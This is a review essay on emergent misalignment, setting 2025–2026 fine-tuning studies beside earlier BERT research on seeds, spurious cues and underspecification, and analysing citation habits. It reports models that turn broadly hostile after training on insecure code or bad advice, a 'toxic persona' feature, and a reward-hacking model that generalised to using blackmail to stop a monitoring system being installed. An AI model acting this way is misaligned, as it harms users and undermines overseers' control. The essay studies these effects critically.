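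Another of Giordani's results is less convincing. The gradients from insecure-code examples and from their educational versions often pointed in opposite directions, which Giordani takes as a sign that the two kinds of training change the model in opposite ways. But Giordani had first subtracted the average gradient, which can make similar gradients look opposed. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The model does respond differently to the two prompts, but training on them could still have similar overall effects.

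To test whether the erosion of safety training fully explained the misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen model, which had no safety training to erode. It answered every question with code, so they rewrote each question as an unfinished web program that needed a reply to its user. After training on insecure code, the model often filled in a misaligned reply, and did so more often than the chat model given the same training and test. It rarely gave misaligned replies after training on secure code.

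This test had a weakness because the questions now looked like the training data. One answer was a line of web code that opens a pop-up saying "join my cult", which is both insecure code and a misaligned reply. Betley and colleagues raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95, checked the remaining answers by hand, and found that they usually contained something worse than bad code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They worked at OpenAI and had access to a version of GPT-4o that the company had trained to answer every request and never trained to refuse harmful ones. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. It had already scored 7% on their misalignment test before this fine-tuning, mainly because it recommended suicide or dangerous activities in a few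 kinds of conversation, but afterwards its misaligned answers spread to many other subjects.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. The version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas the opposite would be expected if the misalignment came only from the erosion of safety training.

These experiments rule out loss of safety training as a full explanation, though it may add to the effect in ordinary chat models. Loss of safety training also doesn't explain why the jailbroken models used as controls stayed friendly even though they had lost their refusals. And Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that models usually don't return to their pretrained harmlessness scores after narrow fine-tuning.

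### A harmful character from the pretraining text

Wang and colleagues think fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned in pretraining. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable idea. Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become more active after the model was trained on bad advice, then tested which of them could change the model's behavior.

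A feature labeled "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features in the final list related to sarcasm. The reasoning models trained to give wrong answers sometimes described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

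In this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people. Training on bad advice then makes the model more likely to imitate people who would give such advice, and those people would also give bad answers on unrelated topics, such as marriage and world government.

A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model assumes that 99% of authors are helpful and 1% are malicious, and that a helpful author would write a piece of insecure code with probability 5%, compared with 90% for a malicious one. After one such example, the probability that the author is malicious rises to 15%. After two it is 77%, and after three 98%. If the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of author are equally likely to write it, so the estimate stays at 1%. The same logic would explain both the broad hostility and the result with educational requests, although fine-tuning doesn't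 literally perform this calculation.

A single shift in character might also explain why the damage is easy to reverse, since it could be quicker to undo than changes to thousands of separate habits. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misaligned answers from an insecure-code version of GPT-4o. A similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

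Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona. How malicious a fine-tuned model's answers were was related to how close the question was to the training data, but they found no such relationship when they prompted a model to play an evil character. They also compared the internal directions that separate misaligned answers from good ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions from medical and financial advice scored 0.77 in one model, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

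There is good evidence that bad-advice datasets, at least, have similar effects inside a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on Turner and colleagues' three datasets and ranked the heads by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original contributions of each model's top five heads lowered its misalignment rate:

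| Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

These rates come from only nine questions, and all three datasets consist of advice, so the result doesn't contradict what Li and colleagues found for code.

Li and colleagues' findings rule out a complete switch that affects every answer equally, but Wang and colleagues' account doesn't require one. A model could adopt a harmful character to different degrees depending on how much a question resembles its training data. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different patterns of bad behavior and activated different mixtures of features, and that code was the most distinctive. Still, the toxic feature was active after training on either code or advice, which is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' unrelated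 directions. The two teams used different models and methods, so it isn't clear which result is more general.

### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

A harmful character explains how a model could become broadly hostile, but not why training doesn't produce a model that writes bad code and is otherwise normal. Such a model would fit the training data just as well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the broad solution is more efficient, meaning it fits the data with a smaller change to the model, and more stable, meaning small disturbances to the weights do less damage to that fit.

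Efficiency can be illustrated with an invented example in which one weight, *g*, controls a general tendency to cause harm and another, *s*, controls a specific difference between medicine and other subjects. The harmfulness of a medical answer is 3*g* + *s*, and that of any other answer is 3*g* − *s*. The factor of three reflects a general tendency that is already well developed after pretraining. Both weights start at zero, and training on bad medical advice raises the harmfulness of medical answers to 1.

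Because *g* has three times the effect of *s*, training changes it three times as much, ending with *g* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.1. Medical answers then have a harmfulness of 1 and other answers 0.8. A narrow solution, in which medical answers have a harmfulness of 1 and other answers 0, needs *g* at about 0.17 and *s* at 0.5. This solution is about 1.7 times as far from the starting point, and the extra distance does not improve the fit to the medical data.

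A penalty for changing answers on other subjects would supply the missing incentive. The same team's earlier report, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes using such a penalty to train models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. A model can therefore learn the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning tends not to produce it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried various learning schedules on one dataset and likewise found no strong run that combined an equally low training loss with better behavior on other subjects. The effect may be less dependable than this suggests, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as answer length, can change the results considerably.

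This explanation is compatible with the one about characters, which proposes what the general tendency is. It is also the closest to the BERT-era work on underspecification. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the solution a model learned often depended on chance. In emergent misalignment, the structure left by pretraining seems to favor the broad solution consistently, much as something common to all 100 BERT models made them fail on passive sentences.

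### The exchange with Nature's referees

In their published reports, the referees disagreed about how new the finding was. Referee 1 called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising" and thought it showed that alignment was more fragile than researchers had believed. The referee was also struck by the educational control, and noted that some answers expressed pleasure in human suffering for its own sake. Most writing about AI risk concerns systems that harm people as a means to some other goal. Referee 1 asked how the finding differed from goal misgeneralization and data poisoning, was satisfied with the authors' reply, and recommended publication.

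Referee 2 initially called the observation original but "of questionable significance". After the authors' first reply, the referee became more critical and argued that three lines of earlier work largely explained the result.

A 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. Referee 2 therefore thought it unsurprising that narrow data could make a model unlearn refusals in general. Betley and colleagues replied that the referee had misunderstood their finding. Refusals prevent misuse by people who ask for something harmful, but their models gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

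The jailbroken control supports the authors on this point, but the refusal paper is more relevant than they suggested when they told the referee that their finding was "unrelated to refusals". That paper showed that one internal direction can govern behavior across many subjects, and the published article cites it as a precedent for the similar idea that shared features drive many kinds of harm.

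The second was research on unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. Referee 2 asked whether the effects of narrow unlearning had also been known to spread. The authors replied that this field mostly studies abilities and knowledge, whereas they had studied propensities, or what a model tends to do with its abilities. Their models had no noticeable loss of ability and used what they knew to give harmful answers. Referee 2 objected that refusing could count as an ability.

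The parallel with unlearning holds whichever label is right. The authors drafted a paragraph saying that the effects of attempts to remove memorized information had also proved hard to confine, but left it out because they thought it would add more speculation than clarity. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) later made the connection directly in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, which studied models that had unlearned refusals in particular domains.

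The third was goal misgeneralization, Referee 2's best argument. In the referee's view, the model infers a hidden objective from the training data and applies it to other questions. Betley and colleagues replied that their models' behavior was too scattered to reflect an objective. In one test, for example, the model behaved much the same whether a prompt offered it points or threatened to take them away.

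That is a good reason not to attribute goals to these models, but it doesn't show that the cause is different. As in CoinRun, the training data fits more than one rule. Insecure code fits both "write bad code" and "be harmful", whether or not the second counts as a goal.

Referee 2 also objected to the name, considering "emergent" a misuse of a term from the study of complex systems, and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment". The authors kept "emergent", partly because other papers had already adopted it.

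Neither side mentioned the research on fine-tuning BERT. The main earlier result that Referee 2 cited was a year old, and the article's reference list contains no study of BERT. The nearest link was an indirect one, when Referee 1 pointed to Shah and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization, which connects that problem to underspecification.

### What a reader in 2022 could have predicted

In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Betley and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this kind of behavior. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result. This is good evidence that the finding surprised the field, but weaker evidence that earlier work gave no reason to expect it, because the experts may not have known that work or thought to apply it.

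Suppose someone in 2022 knew the BERT-era papers and read a description of the insecure-code experiment without its results. They would have had good reason to expect side effects outside programming that a coding test alone would miss. From the transfer studies, they might have guessed that these effects would be larger on prompts the model represented similarly to the training data. They could also have predicted that mixing in good examples would help and that a little retraining would repair much of the damage, though probably not that retraining on health advice could repair the effects of insecure code.

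They would have had much less reason to expect these particular side effects. When an extra task harmed BERT, the model usually got worse at something or applied a crude rule, such as counting shared words. The fine-tuned GPT-4o remained fluent and capable, and its harmful answers on many subjects resembled those of a single kind of person. A system with a misgeneralized goal also stays competent, but its mistake is specific, such as running to the end of a level.

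The role of implied intent would have been just as hard to foresee. In an inference dataset, the label *contradiction* is right or wrong regardless of why the annotator chose it. Nothing in the BERT studies suggested that training on the same answers could make a model hostile or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the user in the training examples had asked for them.

Research on models that write text offered better hints. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a network trained on product reviews that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and setting its value changed the tone of what the network wrote. Joshi and colleagues came closer in 2024, proposing that language models learn truthful and untruthful personas from their pretraining text. They also found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones,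 a result that Wang and colleagues cite. A reader who considered fine-tuning on harmful advice instead of facts could have predicted something like emergent misalignment a year before it was discovered.

The spread of side effects beyond the training task therefore extends what BERT researchers already knew, although Betley and colleagues didn't build on their work. The coherent harmful character and its dependence on implied intent are new relative to the BERT research, even if the cause is a form of underspecification.

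## Emergent misalignment retested with older controls

The BERT literature gave researchers little reason to expect a hostile chat model, but it suggested how to check a report of one. They could repeat the training with new seeds, look for accidental cues in the data, search for better-behaved models with the same training loss, and test the models in more than one way. In 2026, several teams ran checks like these on emergent misalignment.

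### Two seeds for each model

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (May 2026) tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code with two seeds, and trained a control on secure code. They replaced the original eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should". Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as emergently misaligned if the insecure-code model scored significantly lower than its secure-code control. This comparison accounts for any damage that fine-tuning on ordinary code would do.

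Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three with only one. The table gives the gap between the twins' scores, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
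| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein write that six models never showed the effect, but their main table lists seven. The seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed.

The effect would have appeared in 2 of 12 models with the first seed alone, and in 5 of 11 with the second alone. The significance cutoff exaggerates the difference between the seeds, though. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the cutoff with the first seed (p = 0.051). DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also missed it, despite a larger gap than either of Qwen3-235B's, presumably because its scores varied more.

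Two runs are also weak evidence that a model is unaffected. If a model shows no effect in two runs, the true share of runs with the effect could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 11% if it shows no effect in 25 runs. Schreiber and Goldstein have good evidence that insecure code doesn't reliably cause misalignment in every model, but not that any particular model is immune.

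They also reproduced the original result in GPT-4o. On the original eight questions, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, below the 20% that Betley and colleagues had reported. The matching secure-code model did so 0.2% of the time.

### Counting training runs instead of answers

Schreiber and Goldstein's significance test compared hundreds of answers from one pair of models, so it didn't account for differences between training runs. To account for them, researchers have to treat each run as one observation.

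Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did this in a study of cheating. They used reinforcement learning to reward a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for passing faulty tests on coding problems. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more misaligned elsewhere, including in a test where it could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could prevent this wider misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such cheating as acceptable.

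The documents made the misalignment worse. Four runs with them had overall misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, any four of the nine runs would be equally likely to have the four highest scores. Only one of the 126 ways to choose four runs from nine gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, which is the lowest this test can give with so few runs.

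With two runs in each group, there would be only six ways to divide the four runs. Even if both insecure-code runs did worse than both secure-code runs, the two-sided p-value would be 0.33, so Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds could never give a significant result for a single model by this method. Their evidence is stronger for patterns across all the models.

Some training procedures give more consistent results and need fewer repeats. Most results in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) come from a single fine-tuned model per setting. The researchers repeated one setting five times with different samples of training documents, and the rates were very similar. They ran this check on only one model, with an earlier version of their training recipe, so it doesn't cover the rest of the study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose three Greek-language runs differed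 so much, recommend repeating one setup before comparing any others.

### Model size and starting alignment

Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models. The correlation between size and the gap in alignment was 0.67 across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. The only open models that showed the effect with both seeds had more than 200 billion weights.

This pattern depends on a few of the largest models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o might account for it, or that it might reflect differences between model families. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion weights. Size can't be the only factor, because the two DeepSeek models were equally large and only one showed the effect with both seeds.

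They also found that models with better alignment scores at the start lost more alignment during training on insecure code (r = −0.60), but starting alignment didn't predict the gap between the insecure-code model and its secure-code counterpart (r = −0.15, not significant). Better-aligned models apparently lost more after either kind of training, perhaps partly because they had more to lose. This looks like the general forgetting that harmless fine-tuning can cause. It doesn't explain the additional harm from insecure code, so the first correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that emergent misalignment is the loss of earlier safety training.

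### Stopping before misalignment appears

To find out when misalignment began, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. For each of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they found the last copy that wasn't significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, these copies had learned 93% of what the final model would learn about writing insecure code. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned almost the whole task by step 8 of 40, before misalignment appeared.

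A copy that isn't significantly worse may still be somewhat worse. Schreiber and Goldstein also searched backwards from the end of training, so each copy had another chance to pass by luck. To show that a copy is safe enough, they would need an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) develops this approach for repeated training runs, with 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT as one test case.

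Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two of the models instructions meant to bring out bad behavior. When told to be evil, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code copy (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). But early stopping had mostly hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B. Under three such instructions, its early copy gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for the secure-code copy and 52% to 53% for the fully trained model.

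The method worked much less well with other training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 39% of the learning as measured by training loss. No model reached 90% of the learning without becoming misaligned.

They point out that bad medical advice is close to the subject of their test, which includes questions about harm and human safety. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore be the narrow behavior the models were trained to show. Even so, their view that the models are overtrained rather than misaligned fits the code results much better than the medical results.

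OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints from partway through training, so the GPT-4o experiment used a lower learning rate instead, 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure-code model and its twin fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

### Train to zero or stop early?

The advice to stop early seems to contradict Mosbach and colleagues' recipe for BERT, which was to train for 20 passes through the data and reach a training loss close to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still well aligned at step 8, after about 1,000 examples, or a fifth of one pass. Twenty passes through the same data would take about 840 steps, roughly 100 times as many.

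The two recommendations address different problems. Mosbach and colleagues wanted to fix runs that had failed to learn the task, and more steps helped. Schreiber and Goldstein studied models that had already learned the task and kept changing. Both recommendations allow enough training for the model to learn, but they conflict over what to do after that.

Mosbach and colleagues judged their recipe by task accuracy, which didn't fall even when training loss was extremely low. They had no comparable measure of what else the models might have learned. A task score also wouldn't show whether a chat model trained on insecure code had become hostile, since the model writes insecure code well both before and after the change. A developer who followed the BERT recipe with this data would probably have made the misalignment worse while still getting excellent task results.

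Standard early stopping might not help either, because it monitors loss on unseen examples of the same task. Schreiber and Goldstein needed a separate alignment test and a secure-code twin to decide when to stop.

Other studies link longer training to more misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that, for most combinations of model and dataset, answers became more harmful as training loss fell. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defense that limits changes to selected internal features during fine-tuning. The defense worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned with further training.

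Long training isn't always harmful, though. Ouyang and colleagues trained for sixteen passes over the data because people preferred the resulting answers, but their examples were good answers they wanted the model to imitate. The BERT recipe also called for a small learning rate, and that part agrees with the GPT-4o result.

### Twenty-nine learning schedules

If several solutions fit the training data equally well, a developer might be able to find a better-behaved model without raising the loss. To look for one, Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. Some schedules raised the rate repeatedly, which might push a model out of one solution and into another.

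They then searched for pairs in which the run with the lower loss also had the better alignment score. On a set of 24 questions, the biggest advantage was 16 or 17 points out of 100, but this probably included a good deal of luck, because the test was short and 29 runs make 406 pairs. The biggest advantage shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harm. On these larger sets, the correlation between training loss and alignment ranged from 0.51 to 0.84.

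The 100 BERT models, by contrast, scored about equally well on familiar questions, but their scores on HANS varied widely. One explanation is that becoming broadly harmful is such an easy way to fit bad advice that it happens under every schedule, as Soligo and colleagues' work on efficiency would suggest.

The experiments differ in other ways too. McCoy and colleagues changed the seed, while Zhang and colleagues changed the learning schedule. The BERT models differed most on particular sentence types, and an average over hundreds of questions could hide similar differences. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one model and one dataset in this way, and another model might behave differently, since RoBERTa didn't split into clear groups as BERT had. Soligo and colleagues had shown that a narrower solution exists, but changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to be a good way to find it.

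### A recovery that depended on answer length

Accidental cues can also affect experiments on repairing a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage*, published in July, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky answers to questions about money, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again.

The first stage made the model misaligned. In the second, misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 examples, and it stayed low in the third. However, the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the safe answers' apparent lasting protection disappeared, and the third stage made the model misaligned again.

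The abstract describes this as the rapid recovery largely disappearing, but the body of the paper shows more clearly that the lasting protection disappeared.

Length may have had this effect because the model learned to associate longer answers with caution, or because longer answers gave it more text to learn from. Matching the lengths removes both possibilities. Niven and Kao had taken the same approach with BERT's argument test.

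The researchers also looked for an internal sign of misalignment. Turner and colleagues had reported that training suddenly changed direction when their model became misaligned. In the new experiments, such turns didn't reliably coincide with changes in behavior.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The researchers used one model, mainly one dataset and the original eight questions, and they don't say how many seeds they ran. They briefly report a similar pattern with medical advice. The study is good evidence that answer length can distort this kind of experiment, but it doesn't show that length explains other recoveries. For example, OpenAI's researchers also repaired GPT-4o quickly, and it would be worth checking whether answer length played a part.

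### Small models and a broader test

Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect of insecure code in smaller models, but other groups, including Turner and colleagues, have found broad misalignment in small models trained on different data.

A benchmark called EMERGE, released in November, allows a wider comparison. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each model, they left out items on the subject of its training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained on it wouldn't count.

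They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 20% to 60% of answers, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A rise from 60% to 80% is also a shift of 0.5. These are the average shifts over all the behaviors and datasets:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
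| Ministral-3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |

Larger models weren't consistently more susceptible. This doesn't directly contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose correlation relied on models with 200 billion weights or more. The choice of data also explains much of the disagreement. Llama-3.3 showed no increase in misalignment after insecure-code training in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, but it had the second-largest average shift here. Domingues and colleagues also found that insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, averaged over their models, but it still produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which those questions didn't detect.

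The original questions measured the overall amount of misalignment fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but not how it was distributed across behaviors. When two fine-tuned models had the same rate on those questions, they typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they differed most. Resampling the test items for a single model produced a difference of 0.07. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, where success on one stress test did little to predict success on another.

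Part of Ministral-3's high score may reflect lost skill rather than misalignment, because the model lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method did not modify one of its main pathways for combining information in 48 of 64 layers. Each of the 104 models was trained with only one seed, so the published margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

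Low rates of misalignment need particularly careful interpretation. In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but odd material. Its coherent answers were misaligned 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% of the time after training on scatological material. Zhang and colleagues likewise found some broad misalignment after training on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions, though less than after training on the lowest-rated ones.

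A rate of about 5% in a small model might therefore have little to do with harmful training data. But Turner and colleagues' bad-advice datasets produced rates well above that. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, and the average shifts in those models were close to zero. Small models can become broadly misaligned, even if insecure code rarely makes them so.

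## Whether the older work was forgotten, and why

Some of the 2026 retests of emergent misalignment used checks that BERT researchers had relied on years before. *An Emergent Mirage* describes matching the lengths of good and bad answers, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for different solutions with the same training loss. These teams may have known the older work or worked out the checks independently, and looking at their reference lists would be a good first step in finding out which.

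### Six reference lists

Ten papers from earlier sections cover the main BERT-era findings about fine-tuning:

- **Seeds and failed runs:** Phang and colleagues; Dodge and colleagues; Mosbach and colleagues; Zhang, Wu and colleagues
- **Accidental cues:** Gururangan and colleagues; Niven and Kao; McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen
- **Underspecification:** McCoy, Min and Linzen; D'Amour and colleagues
- **Transfer between tasks:** Pruksachatkun and colleagues

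The table shows how many of the ten appear in the reference lists of six safety papers. All six come from earlier sections, and four are about emergent misalignment, so they are not a random sample of safety research.

| Safety paper | Year | Subject | How many of the ten it cites | Closest other older work it cites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | 2023 | Lost refusals | 0 | BERT itself; Kirkpatrick and colleagues on forgetting |
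| Eisenstein and colleagues | 2023 | Reward models | 1 | MultiBERTs |
| Giordani | 2025 | Emergent misalignment | 0 | None |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 2026 | Emergent misalignment | 0 | Tests for social bias from 2020 to 2022 |
| Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues | 2026 | Emergent misalignment | 0 | Kirkpatrick and colleagues on forgetting |
| *An Emergent Mirage* | 2026 | Emergent misalignment | 0 | Gonen and Goldberg on gender bias |

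Of the 60 possible citations from the six newer papers to the ten older ones, only one exists. Eisenstein and colleagues cited D'Amour and colleagues, and those two papers have three authors in common. The referees who reviewed Betley and colleagues' article for *Nature* didn't mention the BERT research either.

Citing none of the ten papers means less for a short paper than for a long one. Zhang and colleagues' workshop paper has only 20 references, and they had a very large number of fine-tuning papers to choose from. The same count for recent fine-tuning papers unrelated to safety would also help. If those rarely cite the ten papers either, the neglect is more general.

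Other safety researchers did use the older work. Feng and colleagues' study of models that admit failure cites D'Amour and colleagues. Several teams working on biased reward models drew on the research into accidental cues, and Shenfeld and colleagues built on earlier work on forgetting. The older work is most clearly missing from research on emergent misalignment.

Of the older ideas, forgetting seems to be the one that safety researchers took up most. Qi, Zeng and colleagues cite Kirkpatrick and colleagues on three different pages, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that forgetting may be part of emergent misalignment. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, before BERT, and ran their tests on images of digits and on video games. The citation shows that safety researchers knew about forgetting in neural networks generally, but it is weak evidence about whether they knew the research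 on fine-tuning language models.

### People who worked in both fields

Mosbach, Maksym Andriushchenko and Klakow wrote the paper that explained BERT's failed runs. Andriushchenko is also the last author of Zhang and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment, which doesn't cite that paper. At least in his case, the missing citation can't mean that he hadn't heard of the earlier work.

The omission is understandable, because the BERT paper is mainly about runs that fail to learn, while the newer study is about models that learn their task and also change in other ways. His earlier experience may still have influenced the new experiments, which varied the learning rate and looked for separate minima, but a reference list can't show that.

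Schreiber and Goldstein cite other work by at least four people who wrote papers on the list of ten. They cite a test for toxic text that Suchin Gururangan co-wrote, and tests for social bias with Jason Phang, Yada Pruksachatkun and Samuel Bowman among the co-authors. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a paper on language models that flatter their users, co-written by Bowman, who had written about degenerate BERT runs with Phang. Qi, Zeng and colleagues likewise cite a 2023 paper by Mosbach that compares fine-tuning with prompting, but not Mosbach's earlier paper on stability.

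Safety papers were citing these researchers, but a particular set of their results seems to have been forgotten, perhaps because the researchers had moved on to other subjects and readers knew them for their newer work.

Another partial exception is Wang and colleagues' study of harmful personas. It cites a 2020 paper by Hao and colleagues for the idea that fine-tuning often reuses mechanisms a model already has, which is close to the study's own explanation of emergent misalignment.

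*An Emergent Mirage* cites a more surprising older source, a 2019 paper by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Other researchers had tried to remove gender bias from these lists, but Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of it remained in a less visible form. *An Emergent Mirage* compares this to safety training that changes only a model's surface behavior, and suggests that emergent misalignment may be equally superficial.

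But it omits the older papers closest to its main finding. The researchers noticed only after their first experiments that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Gururangan and colleagues had reported in 2018 that the length of a hypothesis helped to reveal its label. Someone who had read that paper might have spent a few minutes comparing the answer lengths before training anything.

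### The age of citations

Researchers in natural language processing have worried for some time that their field forgets older work too quickly. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 71,500 papers from the field's main archive. About 62% of the works these papers cited had appeared in the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of citations to works at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021.

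Longer reference lists account for much of that fall. The average number of references in a paper grew by about 42% over the same seven years. If a typical paper in 2014 had 100 references, about 30 were to old works. A typical paper in 2021 would then have had 142 references, about 25 of them to old works. Authors mostly added recent papers and dropped relatively few old ones.

The main BERT-era papers on seeds and underspecification date from 2019 and 2020, so they were only five or six years old when Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment in 2025. Singh and colleagues found that citations usually peak a year after a paper appears and then halve about every four years. On that curve, a paper from 2020 would still have half its peak share of citations in 2025, and a paper from 2018 would have about 30% of its peak in 2026. Age should make these papers less common in reference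 lists, but not absent from them.

Two of the emergent misalignment papers have unusually recent reference lists. Zhang and colleagues' paper and *An Emergent Mirage* have 52 references between them, and 49 (94%) are from 2021 or later. Singh and colleagues found 62% for a similar period. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a topic that began in 2025 has no older literature under its own name.

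Schreiber and Goldstein, on the other hand, read a good deal of older work. They cite a 1962 psychology paper on how people in experiments respond to what they think the researcher wants, and a 2008 paper on the goals an advanced AI might develop. Both papers are much older than BERT, but they come from psychology and AI safety theory, not from research on fine-tuning.

### Is the short memory peculiar to language research?

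Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, replied to Singh and colleagues with a comparison across 15 fields. They used about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. In natural language processing, the average age of a cited work fell from 10.9 years to 6.15. The other three AI fields they studied showed the same trend:

| Field | Average age of cited works, 2013 | 2022 |
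| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Machine learning | 10.9 years | 7.6 years |
| Natural language processing | 10.9 years | 6.2 years |
| Computer vision | 9.5 years | 5.9 years |

The average age of cited papers changed little in the rest of computer science and rose in several other fields, including mathematics and high-energy physics. Nguyen and Eger therefore think the trend toward citing newer work comes from the speed of AI research rather than from a bias specific to language researchers.

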